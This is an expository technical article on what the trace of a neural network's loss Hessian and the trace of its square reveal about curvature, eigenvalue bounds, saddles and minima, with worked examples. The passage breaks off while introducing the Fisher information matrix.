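# The Trace of a Neural Network's Loss Hessian and the Trace of Its Square: What They Show About Curvature

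## What are the loss Hessian, its trace and the trace of its square?

The loss Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's weights. It describes how the loss surface curves around a given setting of the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another. We can use these eigenvalues to answer most questions about the surface's local shape, such as whether training has stopped at a minimum or a saddle point, and how much the loss rises when we perturb the weights.

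A network with a million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so computing all of its eigenvalues is infeasible in practice. It takes much less computation to estimate the trace, Tr(H), which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and the trace of the squared matrix, Tr(H²), which equals the sum of their squares. Much of the research on saddle points, "sharp" and "flat" solutions, and why trained networks work on new data relies on one or both of these numbers.

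### From the loss to its curvatures

A network computes its output from an input and D adjustable numbers called parameters (mostly weights), which form a vector θ. The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples, for instance by the average squared error. The gradient of L is the vector of its D first derivatives, and it points in the direction in which L increases fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction.

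At a critical point θ* the gradient is zero, so the slope gives no information about the surroundings and the second derivatives take over. The entry of the Hessian H in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a smooth loss the order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. Taylor's theorem then gives, for a small displacement Δ,

L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

with an error that shrinks like the cube of the length of Δ.

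Every symmetric D by D matrix has D perpendicular unit eigenvectors uᵢ, each of which the matrix simply multiplies by a real eigenvalue λᵢ, so Huᵢ = λᵢuᵢ. If cᵢ is the component of Δ along uᵢ, the quadratic term becomes ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λ_D c_D²). The loss surface near a critical point is therefore a sum of D parabolas, and the signs of the eigenvalues determine what kind of point it is. If all are positive, every parabola opens upward and θ* is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. (*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, requires only that the loss decrease in one direction, a looser definition that would also include maxima.) The index of the critical point is the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative.

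This classification can fail when the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The functions θ³, θ⁴ and −θ⁴ all have a zero second derivative at θ = 0, but only θ⁴ has a minimum there. A critical point with at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate, and second derivatives alone cannot determine its type unless the other eigenvalues include both positive and negative values. This matters for neural networks because their minima are very often degenerate.

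The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the steepest upward curvature at the point. Many papers, including *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026), call it "sharpness". Others use the word for several measures. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the trace, λmax and two noise-based variants of them as sharpness metrics. Papers that disagree about "sharpness" may therefore be measuring different things.

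### The two identities

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so Tr(H) is the sum of the D "pure" second derivatives ∂²L/∂θᵢ². To see that it also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, put the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix Λ. Then H = QΛQᵀ, and QᵀQ is the identity matrix because the columns are perpendicular and have length one. For any two square matrices of the same size, Tr(AB) = Tr(BA). Hence

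Tr(H) = Tr(QΛQᵀ) = Tr(ΛQᵀQ) = Tr(Λ) = λ₁ + … + λ_D.

Squaring H gives QΛQᵀQΛQᵀ = QΛ²Qᵀ, since the inner QᵀQ drops out. The same argument yields

Tr(H²) = λ₁² + … + λ_D².

Tr(H²) is also the sum of the squares of all D² entries of H, including the off-diagonal ones, so its square root is the Frobenius norm of H. To see this, note that the i-th diagonal entry of H² is the sum over j of HᵢⱼHⱼᵢ. Each of those products is Hᵢⱼ² because H is symmetric, and the trace adds these sums over i. Tr(H²) is therefore zero only if every second derivative is zero, whereas Tr(H) can be zero where the loss is strongly curved, because positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel.

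Tr(H²) is easy to confuse with (Tr H)², the square of the trace, particularly because some papers write the latter as tr(H)². If the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, Tr(H²) is 9 + 1 = 10, while (Tr H)² is 2² = 4. If there are a thousand eigenvalues all equal to 1, Tr(H²) is a thousand and (Tr H)² is a million. In general, (Tr H)² minus Tr(H²) equals twice the sum of the products of all pairs of eigenvalues, which can be positive or negative. The quotient (Tr H)²/Tr(H²) is called the participation ratio. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero, so for a Hessian without negative eigenvalues it roughly counts the directions that account for most of the curvature.

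Dividing by D turns the two sums into statistics of the eigenvalues. Their mean is μ = Tr(H)/D. Their variance is the average of (λᵢ − μ)², which expands to the average of λᵢ² minus μ²:

σ² = Tr(H²)/D − μ².

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) starts from these two formulas for a small classifier and derives both traces from its weights and training data, without computing any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues need not follow a bell curve, though. Suppose that a million-parameter network has ten eigenvalues of 100 and that all the others are zero. Then Tr(H) = 1,000 and Tr(H²) = 100,000, so μ is 0.001 and σ is about 0.32. These values give little hint of the ten directions with a curvature of 100. The participation ratio is more informative here because it is 10, the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

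Both traces also depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies Tr(H) by c and Tr(H²) by c². Omae and colleagues sum the loss over the training examples, while many others average it. With a thousand examples, summing makes Tr(H) a thousand times larger and Tr(H²) a million times larger for the same network.

### What the traces mean for a disturbed network

Suppose that every weight at a critical point receives an independent Gaussian nudge εᵢ with mean zero and a small variance s². The loss changes by about ½εᵀHε, which is half the sum of all terms Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ. On average εᵢεⱼ is zero when i and j differ and s² when they are the same, so only the diagonal of H survives the averaging:

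average rise in loss ≈ s² Tr(H)/2.

The trace therefore measures how much random noise in the weights raises the loss on average, while λmax measures the rise from the worst perturbation of a given length. Cheng and colleagues use the relation to estimate the trace. They add noise to the weights, average the rise in loss over many draws and divide by the variance of the noise. The result tends to half the trace as the noise shrinks. Their values aren't directly comparable with others, though. They make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size, so they obtain the trace of a rescaled Hessian, in which each entry Hᵢⱼ is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|.

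Tr(H²) describes what the same noise does to the gradient. At the critical point the gradient is zero, and after the nudge it is approximately Hε. Its squared length is εᵀH²ε, and the averaging step from before, with H² in place of H, gives

average squared gradient ≈ s² Tr(H²).

Downward and upward curvature of the same size add equally to Tr(H²), so they don't cancel. Tr(H²) also determines how much the change in loss varies from one draw to the next. In terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ of H, the change is ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λ_D c_D²), where the cᵢ are the components of the draw along the eigenvectors and are independent Gaussians with variance s². Each cᵢ² has variance 2s⁴, so the change in loss has variance s⁴Tr(H²)/2.

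Both traces appear in a training objective from *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025). The objective averages exp(t × loss) over random draws of the noise, takes the logarithm, and divides by t. For t near zero this is the ordinary average loss under noise, and raising t gives more importance to the draws with the highest loss. Within the quadratic approximation, and for small t, the penalty at a critical point is s²Tr(H)/2 + t s⁴Tr(H²)/4. The Tr(H) term is the effect of noise on the average loss, and the Tr(H²) term is the first correction for the extra importance given to high-loss draws.

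*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (Pouplin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that, to leading order, a step of small length r in any direction from a critical point changes the loss by at most ½r²√Tr(H²). This bound is often loose because the curvature in any direction is at most the largest |λᵢ| in size, and √Tr(H²) can be far larger than that if many eigenvalues contribute.

All of this assumes a smooth loss and small noise. Many networks use the ReLU, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so it has no second derivative at zero. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) chooses noise small enough that, with high probability, no ReLU input changes sign and the Taylor expansion remains valid.

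### Two parameters: the traces settle everything

With only two parameters there are two eigenvalues, and two numbers are enough to recover them. Since (λ₁ + λ₂)² = λ₁² + λ₂² + 2λ₁λ₂, the determinant of H, which is the product λ₁λ₂, satisfies

det H = ((Tr H)² − Tr(H²))/2.

For a loss with two parameters, a critical point is a saddle when the determinant of H is negative, or equivalently when Tr(H²) is larger than (Tr H)². If Tr(H²) is smaller, the eigenvalues have the same sign, and the point is a minimum if Tr(H) is positive and a maximum if it is negative. If the two are equal, at least one eigenvalue is zero and the test is inconclusive. The eigenvalues are ½(Tr(H) ± √(2Tr(H²) − (Tr H)²)).

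Pouplin and colleagues show that at a critical point, in any number of dimensions, (Tr H)² − Tr(H²) equals the scalar curvature of the loss surface. Scalar curvature, a quantity from Riemannian geometry, compares the volume of a small ball drawn within the surface to that of a ball of the same radius in flat space. It is positive when the ball within the surface has less volume, as at the bottom of a bowl, and negative when it has more, as on a two-dimensional saddle. With three or more parameters, the sign of the scalar curvature no longer separates saddles from minima, and the two traces give only bounds on the eigenvalues.

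### The smallest network

The simplest network with two layers has one weight in each. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so for an input of 1 its output is ab. With a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss,

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The first derivatives are (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. Both vanish if ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and otherwise only at the origin, where it is ½. Differentiating again gives the Hessian: its diagonal entries are b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. At every point, critical or not,

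Tr(H) = a² + b² and Tr(H²) = a⁴ + b⁴ + 2(2ab − 1)².

At the origin, the diagonal entries are zero and the off-diagonal entries are −1. So Tr(H) = 0 and Tr(H²) = 2, the determinant is −1, and the point is a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss falls when a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises when they move with opposite signs. Changing one weight alone doesn't change the loss, because the product stays at zero, and this is why the diagonal entries are zero. All the curvature comes from the interaction between the two layers, which contributes to Tr(H²) but not to Tr(H). Pouplin and colleagues warn that positive and negative curvature can cancel like this in general, making a saddle look flat when judged by its trace alone.

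At the minima, where ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the determinant a²b² − 1 is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the trace, a² + b². Unusually, Tr(H²) and (Tr H)² are therefore equal, both being (a² + b²)². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss does not change. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, reaches the same pair of eigenvalues through gradient descent. A step of size η multiplies small displacements from such a minimum by 1 in one direction and by 1 − η(a² + b²) in the other. The two-parameter test is inconclusive at all of these points because they are degenerate, but they are minima because the squared error is zero there and cannot be negative.

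The table compares the saddle with two of the minima, using the noise formulas above with s = 0.1.

| Point (a, b) | Eigenvalues | Tr(H) | Tr(H²) | Average rise in loss | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), saddle | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1), minimum | 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| (10, 0.1), minimum | 100.01 and 0 | 100.01 | about 10,002 | 0.50 | about 100 |

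The exact values of the average rise in loss exceed the tabulated ones by only s⁴/2, or 0.00005.

The two minima in the table compute the same function, since both multiply the input by 1, but their traces differ by a factor of fifty and their squared traces by a factor of 2,500. The trace on this curve is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 2, and has no upper limit. More generally, Gan shows that for any smooth loss l that depends only on the product ab, the trace is l″(ab)(a² + b²), and that at a minimum it equals λmax, so minima of arbitrarily large λmax lie along the same curve. Scalar curvature can't rank these minima, because it is zero wherever the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, as it does at all of them.

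Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) find in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* that the trace at a perfect fit is also a weighted sum of squared weights for wider two-layer networks without nonlinearities, if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Each squared first-layer weight is multiplied by the number of network outputs, and each squared second-layer weight by the number of inputs.

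## What can the two numbers prove about the eigenvalues?

Tr(H) and Tr(H²) determine the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the D eigenvalues, and a single member of a set can only lie so far from the mean before it pushes the standard deviation above σ. Wolkowicz and Styan (1980), in *Bounds for eigenvalues using traces*, used this to confine the largest eigenvalue λmax and the smallest eigenvalue λmin to intervals:

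μ + σ/√(D−1) ≤ λmax ≤ μ + σ√(D−1),

μ − σ√(D−1) ≤ λmin ≤ μ − σ/√(D−1).

These bounds hold for any matrix with real eigenvalues. The loss Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the bounds hold at every setting of the weights, whether or not the gradient is zero. The bounds are wide for a large network. With a million parameters, λmax may lie anywhere from about 0.001σ to about 1,000σ above the mean.

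### Why the bounds hold

Let dᵢ = λᵢ − μ be the deviation of each eigenvalue from the mean. The deviations sum to zero and their squares sum to Dσ². Pick any one eigenvalue λⱼ. The other D−1 deviations must sum to −dⱼ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squares of D−1 numbers with that sum add up to at least dⱼ²/(D−1), which they reach when all the numbers are equal. Therefore

Dσ² ≥ dⱼ² + dⱼ²/(D−1) = dⱼ²D/(D−1),

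and so |dⱼ| ≤ σ√(D−1). This gives the upper bound on λmax and the lower bound on λmin.

For the other two bounds, Sharma, Kumar and Saini (2014), in *Note on Bounds for Eigenvalues using Traces*, start from an inequality of Bhatia and Davis. Every eigenvalue lies between λmin and λmax, so the product (λmax − λᵢ)(λᵢ − λmin) is never negative. Averaging it over all the eigenvalues gives

σ² ≤ (λmax − μ)(μ − λmin).

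The factor μ − λmin is at most σ√(D−1), as just shown, so λmax − μ is at least σ/√(D−1). The same argument with the two factors swapped gives the upper bound on λmin.

These inequalities hold for any list of real numbers, and they are much older than their use on eigenvalues. *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory* (Jensen, 1999) attributes the bounds at distance σ√(D−1) to a theorem that Laguerre proved in 1880 about polynomials with only real roots. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial, whose first three coefficients carry the same information as the two traces. The economist Paul Samuelson published Laguerre's bounds again in 1968 as a statement about how far one observation can be from the average. Brunk published the bounds at distance σ/√(D−1) in 1959.

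Jensen also gives the exact conditions for equality. The largest eigenvalue reaches its upper bound only if the other D−1 eigenvalues are all equal, and λmin is then at its upper bound too. The largest eigenvalue reaches its lower bound only if the D−1 largest eigenvalues are all equal, and λmin is then at its lower bound.

Similar bounds exist for the eigenvalues in between. Number them from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. Then

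μ − σ√((k−1)/(D−k+1)) ≤ λₖ ≤ μ + σ√((D−k)/k).

The upper bound comes from splitting the eigenvalues into the k largest, with average A, and the rest. The total variance σ² is at least the variance between the two groups, which is (A − μ)²k/(D−k). So A is at most μ + σ√((D−k)/k), and λₖ, the smallest of its group, is at most A. The lower bound follows in the same way from a split after the (k−1)th eigenvalue. Merikoski and Virtanen (2001) point out in *Best possible bounds for ordered positive numbers using their sum and product* that no better bounds are possible from the two traces alone, provided that the sharper bounds at distance σ/√(D−1) from μ are used for λ₁ and λ_D where they apply. Each bound is attained by a spectrum with only two distinct values.

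### What the traces prove about signs

At a critical point, the signs of the eigenvalues matter more than their exact sizes. The sign of Tr(H) and the participation ratio, (Tr H)²/Tr(H²), determine what we can prove about those signs from the two traces.

| Tr(H) | Participation ratio | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any value | At least one eigenvalue is negative |
| Any sign | Below 1 | There are both positive and negative eigenvalues |
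| Positive | r, between 1 and D−1 | At least r eigenvalues are positive; the others may have either sign |
| Positive | Above D−1 | All eigenvalues are positive |

A negative trace proves that at least one eigenvalue is negative, because a sum cannot be negative unless one of its terms is. A participation ratio below 1 means that (Tr H)² − Tr(H²) is negative. This difference equals twice the sum of the products of all pairs of eigenvalues, so some pair must have opposite signs, and a critical point with this property is a saddle. Negative scalar curvature at a critical point is the same condition, so it also proves a saddle in any number of dimensions.

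To count the positive eigenvalues, suppose there are P of them. Tr(H) is at most their sum, because the remaining eigenvalues add nothing or subtract. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their sum is at most the square root of P times the sum of their squares, and hence at most √(P·Tr(H²)). If Tr(H) is positive, squaring gives

P ≥ (Tr H)²/Tr(H²).

So the participation ratio, which section 1 introduced as a rough count of the directions that carry the curvature, is also a guaranteed lower limit on the number of upward directions, even when some eigenvalues are negative. If the ratio exceeds D−1, then P must be D, because P is a whole number no greater than D. This happens exactly when the lower bound on λmin, μ − σ√(D−1), is positive.

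These tests are as strong as any test based only on Tr(H) and Tr(H²) can be. If the trace is positive and the participation ratio is strictly between 1 and D−1, the same two traces can belong to a minimum or to a saddle. One spectrum with these traces has a single large eigenvalue and D−1 equal ones at μ − σ/√(D−1), which are positive because the ratio is above 1. Another has D−1 equal eigenvalues above the mean and one at μ − σ√(D−1), which is negative because the ratio is below D−1. With two parameters, the range from 1 to D−1 shrinks to a single value, so the traces could settle nearly every case in section 1. With a million parameters, the range covers almost all the values possible for a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, since Omae and colleagues prove that any such nonzero Hessian has a participation ratio between 1 and D.

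The two traces can prove that all eigenvalues of a small matrix are positive. Merikoski and Virtanen work through a four-by-four example from the 1980 paper, a matrix whose trace is 22 and whose square has trace 154. Its participation ratio is 484/154, or about 3.14. Because this is above 3, all four eigenvalues must be positive. Their actual values are 9.38, 6.42, 4.78 and 1.43. The bounds put the largest between 7.16 and 10.47 and the smallest between 0.53 and 3.84.

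For a network this test is close to useless. It requires σ to be less than μ/√(D−1), so with a million parameters the standard deviation of the curvatures would have to be less than about a tenth of a percent of their mean. A single zero eigenvalue also makes the test fail, because the remaining D−1 can't give a participation ratio above D−1. The minima of neural networks very often have zero eigenvalues, and the traces can't be used to prove that those points are minima even if both are known exactly.

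A saddle is easier to prove. Another matrix from Merikoski and Virtanen, with six rows, has trace 0, and the trace of its square is 144. Its participation ratio is 0, so it must have eigenvalues of both signs. The bounds show that the largest is at least 2.19 and the smallest at most −2.19; their true values are 8.82 and −5.62. The diagonal entries give slightly better bounds, because λmax is at least the largest diagonal entry, here 3, and λmin is at most the smallest, here −3. A Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue if even one weight has a negative second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ², whatever the traces are.

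### A minimum and a saddle with the same traces

Two spectra with four eigenvalues each show how little the traces may reveal about signs:

| Spectrum | Tr(H) | Tr(H²) | λmax | λmin | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {5, 1, 1, 1} | 8 | 25 + 3 = 28 | 5 | 1 | Minimum |
| {3, 3, 3, −1} | 8 | 27 + 1 = 28 | 3 | −1 | Saddle |

Here μ = 2 and σ² = 28/4 − 4 = 3. Since D − 1 = 3, σ√(D−1) = 3 and σ/√(D−1) = 1, so λmax is between 3 and 5 and λmin is between −1 and 1. None of these bounds can be tightened, because the minimum has λmax = 5 and λmin = 1, and the saddle has λmax = 3 and λmin = −1. The participation ratio is 64/28, or about 2.3. The number of positive eigenvalues can't be less than this ratio, so it is at least three, which is the number at the saddle.

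The loss functions ½(5a² + b² + c² + d²) and ½(3a² + 3b² + 3c² − d²) have these spectra at the origin. For both functions, the Gaussian noise of section 1 raises the loss by 4s² on average, the average squared gradient is 28s², and the variance of the change in loss is 14s⁴. A researcher who measured only these three quantities could not tell the first function's minimum from the second's saddle.

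Sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues can distinguish the minimum from the saddle. The cubes sum to 125 + 3 = 128 for the minimum and 81 − 1 = 80 for the saddle. Higher powers can also tighten the bounds, though not always by much. For the four-by-four matrix above, Sharma and colleagues use the trace of a fourth power and raise the lower bound on λmax only from 7.16 to 7.26. *Some central moments inequalities with applications* (2025) gets larger improvements from higher powers of a shifted matrix. In an example with the same outer Wolkowicz–Styan bounds, 10.47 and 0.53, it narrows λmax to between 8.13 and 9.38 and raises the lower bound on λmin to 1.25.

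The determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, also distinguishes the two spectra, since it is 5 for the minimum and −27 for the saddle. But it is zero whenever any eigenvalue is zero, so it would be of little help at a network's degenerate minima.

### Ten outliers among a million eigenvalues

Section 1 described a million-parameter network with ten eigenvalues of 100 and all others zero. Changing half of those zeros to 0.001 and the other half to −0.001 gives a crude version of what researchers find in trained networks, which have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero.

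The small eigenvalues cancel in Tr(H), which stays at 1,000. Their squares add up to only 1, so Tr(H²) rises from 100,000 to 100,001, and the participation ratio stays within a thousandth of 10. But the spectrum now has 499,995 downward directions instead of none, so a critical point with this spectrum is a saddle with an index of almost one half. The two traces prove that at least ten eigenvalues are positive, but they don't determine the signs of the other 999,990.

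This insensitivity does little harm when predicting what noise does to the loss, because such small curvatures barely change it, but it matters a great deal when checking whether training has stopped at a minimum. Even large negative eigenvalues can go undetected if positive ones outweigh them. If ten of the tiny eigenvalues became −60, Tr(H) would fall to about 400 and Tr(H²) would rise to about 136,000. The participation ratio would be about 1.2, and the saddle test would still be inconclusive. If they became −70 instead, the ratio would be about 0.6, which would prove a saddle.

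The bounds on λmax are also loose. In the original ten-outlier example with the tiny eigenvalues, μ is 0.001 and σ is about 0.316, so the bounds are 0.0013 and 316, while the true λmax is 100.

The upper bound is too high by a factor of √10. In general, if k eigenvalues equal Λ and the rest are zero, with D much larger than k, the bound is too high by a factor of about √k. The mean is then negligible, and σ√(D−1) is close to √Tr(H²), which is √k·Λ. The bound has to allow for a single eigenvalue of √k·Λ, which would give the same Tr(H²). The trace of H would differ, but tiny changes to the many other eigenvalues could make up the difference. With a single outlier Λ and zeros elsewhere, the mean is Λ/D and σ√(D−1) is Λ(D−1)/D. These add up to Λ, so the bound is exact, as Omae and colleagues also prove. By the equality condition above, it remains exact if the other eigenvalues are not zero but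 all have the same value.

The Wolkowicz–Styan upper bound is never higher than √Tr(H²), the simpler limit on curvature from section 1, but in this example including Tr(H) lowers the limit by less than 0.001 from about 316. The trace lowers it noticeably only when the participation ratio is a substantial fraction of D.

Tr(H) is more useful if there is some other reason to believe that no eigenvalue is negative. Each λᵢ² is then at most λmax·λᵢ, and summing over all the eigenvalues gives Tr(H²) ≤ λmax·Tr(H). So

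Tr(H²)/Tr(H) ≤ λmax ≤ √Tr(H²).

The upper limit divided by the lower one is the square root of the participation ratio. For ten equal outliers and zeros elsewhere, the lower limit is 100,000/1,000 = 100, which equals λmax. Adding the small positive and negative eigenvalues raises it to 100.001, slightly above λmax. The lower limit can exceed λmax only if some eigenvalues are negative, so someone who knew λmax and both traces could prove that the point is a saddle. But the two values differ by only one part in 100,000, so estimates of the traces would have to be at least that accurate.

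The traces show more about groups of eigenvalues than about the single largest one. The bound for the k largest shows that the ten largest eigenvalues in this example average at most about 100, so they can't all be near 316. The thousandth largest is at most about 10. The traces thus prove that only a small fraction of the directions have strong upward curvature, but they leave the steepest curvature uncertain by a factor of more than three.

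If we again assume that no eigenvalue is negative, the upper bound is at most (1 + √D)/2 times λmax. That factor is about 500 for a million parameters and 2.3 for thirteen. With λmax fixed, the bound is a convex function of the other eigenvalues, so it is largest when each of them is either zero or equal to λmax. If a fraction x of all the eigenvalues equal λmax, the bound is λmax(x + √((D−1)x(1−x))), and maximizing this over x between 0 and 1 gives the factor (1 + √D)/2.

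### The bound in a network with 13 parameters

There is no general exact formula for the eigenvalues of a large matrix, so Omae and colleagues put their formulas for the two traces into the Wolkowicz–Styan upper bound. Their network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function f and sorts inputs into two classes. In their main experiment, it has 13 parameters. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

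For example i, let xᵢ be the input, yᵢₙ the weighted sum that enters hidden unit n, and rᵢ the vector of hidden outputs f(yᵢₙ). Let vₙ be the weight from hidden unit n to the output, pᵢ the predicted probability of class 1, and qᵢ the correct label, 0 or 1. Written as a sum over examples, the trace is

Tr(H) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)(1 + |rᵢ|²) + Σᵢ (1 + |xᵢ|²)[pᵢ(1−pᵢ) Σₙ vₙ²f′(yᵢₙ)² + (pᵢ−qᵢ) Σₙ vₙf″(yᵢₙ)].

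The sum before the square bracket comes from the output weights. The factor pᵢ(1−pᵢ) is largest, at ¼, when the predicted probability pᵢ is ½, and it approaches 0 as the prediction becomes certain. The factor 1 + |rᵢ|² is the squared length of the vector of hidden outputs, plus 1 for the bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so with a sigmoid activation this sum is less than I(N+1)/4, where I is the number of examples and N is the number of hidden units.

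The rest of the formula comes from the first-layer weights and grows with the squared length of the input. The f′ term in the bracket measures how strongly changing these weights moves the output, so it contains the squared output weights. It can't be negative. The f″ term multiplies the prediction error pᵢ − qᵢ by the curvature of the activation function, and is the only term in the formula that can be negative. It is zero for a linear activation because f″ is zero.

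Squaring H produces a product for every pair of examples, so the squared trace is a double sum:

Tr(H²) = Σᵢⱼ (1 + xᵢ·xⱼ)²φᵢⱼ + 2 Σᵢⱼ (1 + xᵢ·xⱼ)ψᵢⱼ + Σᵢⱼ (1 + rᵢ·rⱼ)²ωᵢⱼ.

The φ terms come from the block of H for the first-layer weights, and the ω terms from the block for the output weights. The ψ terms come from the entries that link the two layers, which appear twice because H is symmetric, and have no counterpart in Tr(H). The coefficient ωᵢⱼ is pᵢ(1−pᵢ)pⱼ(1−pⱼ), while φᵢⱼ and ψᵢⱼ also depend on the output weights, the prediction errors and the derivatives of f. The dot products matter most for the structure. Two examples whose inputs or hidden outputs point in similar directions can add more to Tr(H²) than two at right angles, whereas Tr(H) involves no such comparison between examples.

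To test the formulas, Omae and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three sigmoid hidden units on 50 data points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. They started gradient descent from 500 random settings, drawing each parameter uniformly between −10 and 10 to reach a wide variety of critical points. As a practical substitute for requiring a gradient of exactly zero, they counted a run as converged once the gradient's length fell below a thousandth of its starting value. Of the 500 runs, 460 converged, and removing near-duplicates left 353 approximate critical points.

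The formulas agreed with numerical calculations of the Hessian and both traces. The upper bound was also close to the numerically computed λmax across the 353 points, and it followed λmax closely throughout training in the two runs that ended with the highest and the lowest bound. But the network had only 13 parameters, so the bound can exceed λmax by a factor of at most 2.3 at any point without negative eigenvalues. The close agreement therefore gives little reason to expect the bound to be as close in a large network, unless a single eigenvalue dominates there too.

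Most of the 353 points had low bounds, but some had much higher ones. Omae and colleagues divided them into 317 with low bounds and 36 with high bounds, and tested each network on 1,000 new data points. They scored the networks by macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases in each class and averages the results over the two classes. The high-bound networks had a lower median score and varied much more than the low-bound networks, whose scores were consistent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant at the 1% level. In the two networks with the highest bounds, the line separating the classes was badly distorted.

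I think this is weak evidence that sharpness causes a distorted boundary. All the networks solved the same small problem, and the bound tended to rise with the size of the output weights, so large output weights could plausibly produce both a distorted boundary and a high bound. The comparison also doesn't show that the bound adds any predictive value beyond λmax, which is easy to compute for a 13-by-13 matrix.

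In a wider network with ten hidden units and 41 parameters, Omae and colleagues found 420 distinct critical points whose bounds were significantly higher than those of the smaller network. Part of the increase may come from the inequality itself, because the bound can be up to 2.3 times λmax with 13 parameters and up to 3.7 times with 41. Separating this effect from any real increase in λmax would require comparing λmax in the two networks.

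The link between a low bound and good test scores should also fail when a network becomes fully confident and correct on every training example. As the network approaches this state, both pᵢ(1−pᵢ) and pᵢ − qᵢ go to zero. Every term in the two trace formulas contains one of these factors, so the traces and the bound also go to zero, unless the weights grow fast enough to compensate. Omae and colleagues note that such a network would count as flat even though it may be severely overfitted, meaning that it has fitted accidents of the training data.

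The closed formulas cover only networks with one hidden layer, two classes and the cross-entropy loss. For these networks, the bound's gradient also has an exact formula, and *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound as a penalty during training.

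## What determines the size of the two traces in a network?

Omae and colleagues derived their trace formulas for a single hidden layer, but the same two kinds of terms occur in networks of any depth. They divide the loss Hessian into two matrices, H = G + S, where G contains the terms that measure how strongly the weights affect the output, and S contains the terms that multiply a prediction error by a second derivative of the network. The traces of G and G² depend on the length of the output's gradients, their similarity across training examples and, for classifiers, the confidence of the predictions. S depends on the remaining prediction errors, and it can add a lot to Tr(H²) while adding little or nothing to Tr(H).

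### Splitting the Hessian with the chain rule

Let fᵢ be the output of a one-output network on training example i, gᵢ the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the weights, and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of fᵢ. For N examples the training loss is L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(fᵢ), and the chain rule gives its gradient as (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′gᵢ. Both ℓᵢ′ and gᵢ change with the weights, so differentiating again produces two sums:

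H = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′∇²fᵢ.

The sum with ℓᵢ″ is the Gauss–Newton matrix G, and the sum with ℓᵢ′ is the residual part S. The matrix ∇²fᵢ contains the second derivatives of the output, not of the loss. If the network has several outputs, ℓᵢ″ becomes the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, and S has one term per output.

The curvature of G along a unit vector v is vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″(gᵢ·v)². Squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the output, so ℓᵢ″ is never negative, and neither are the eigenvalues of G. Any negative curvature must therefore come from S, which is why random-matrix models can relate the index of a critical point to its loss. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes G as the exact Hessian of the loss after we replace the network, but not the loss function, with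 its linear approximation at the current weights.

In the two-weight network of section 1, the output is ab and its gradient is (b, a). G has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, while S has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries ab − 1. At the origin G is zero, so S alone produces the saddle's eigenvalues of 1 and −1. On the curve of minima, where ab = 1, S is zero and G is the whole Hessian.

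### The Fisher information matrix

Many results about G appear in the literature as results about the Fisher information matrix, F. This matrix treats the network as a probability model, whose outputs for an input xᵢ define a distribution p(y|xᵢ) over possible labels y. To compute F, draw a label from that distribution, take the gradient of log p(y|xᵢ) with respect to the weights, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over draws and examples:

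F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[∇log p(y|xᵢ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ)ᵀ].

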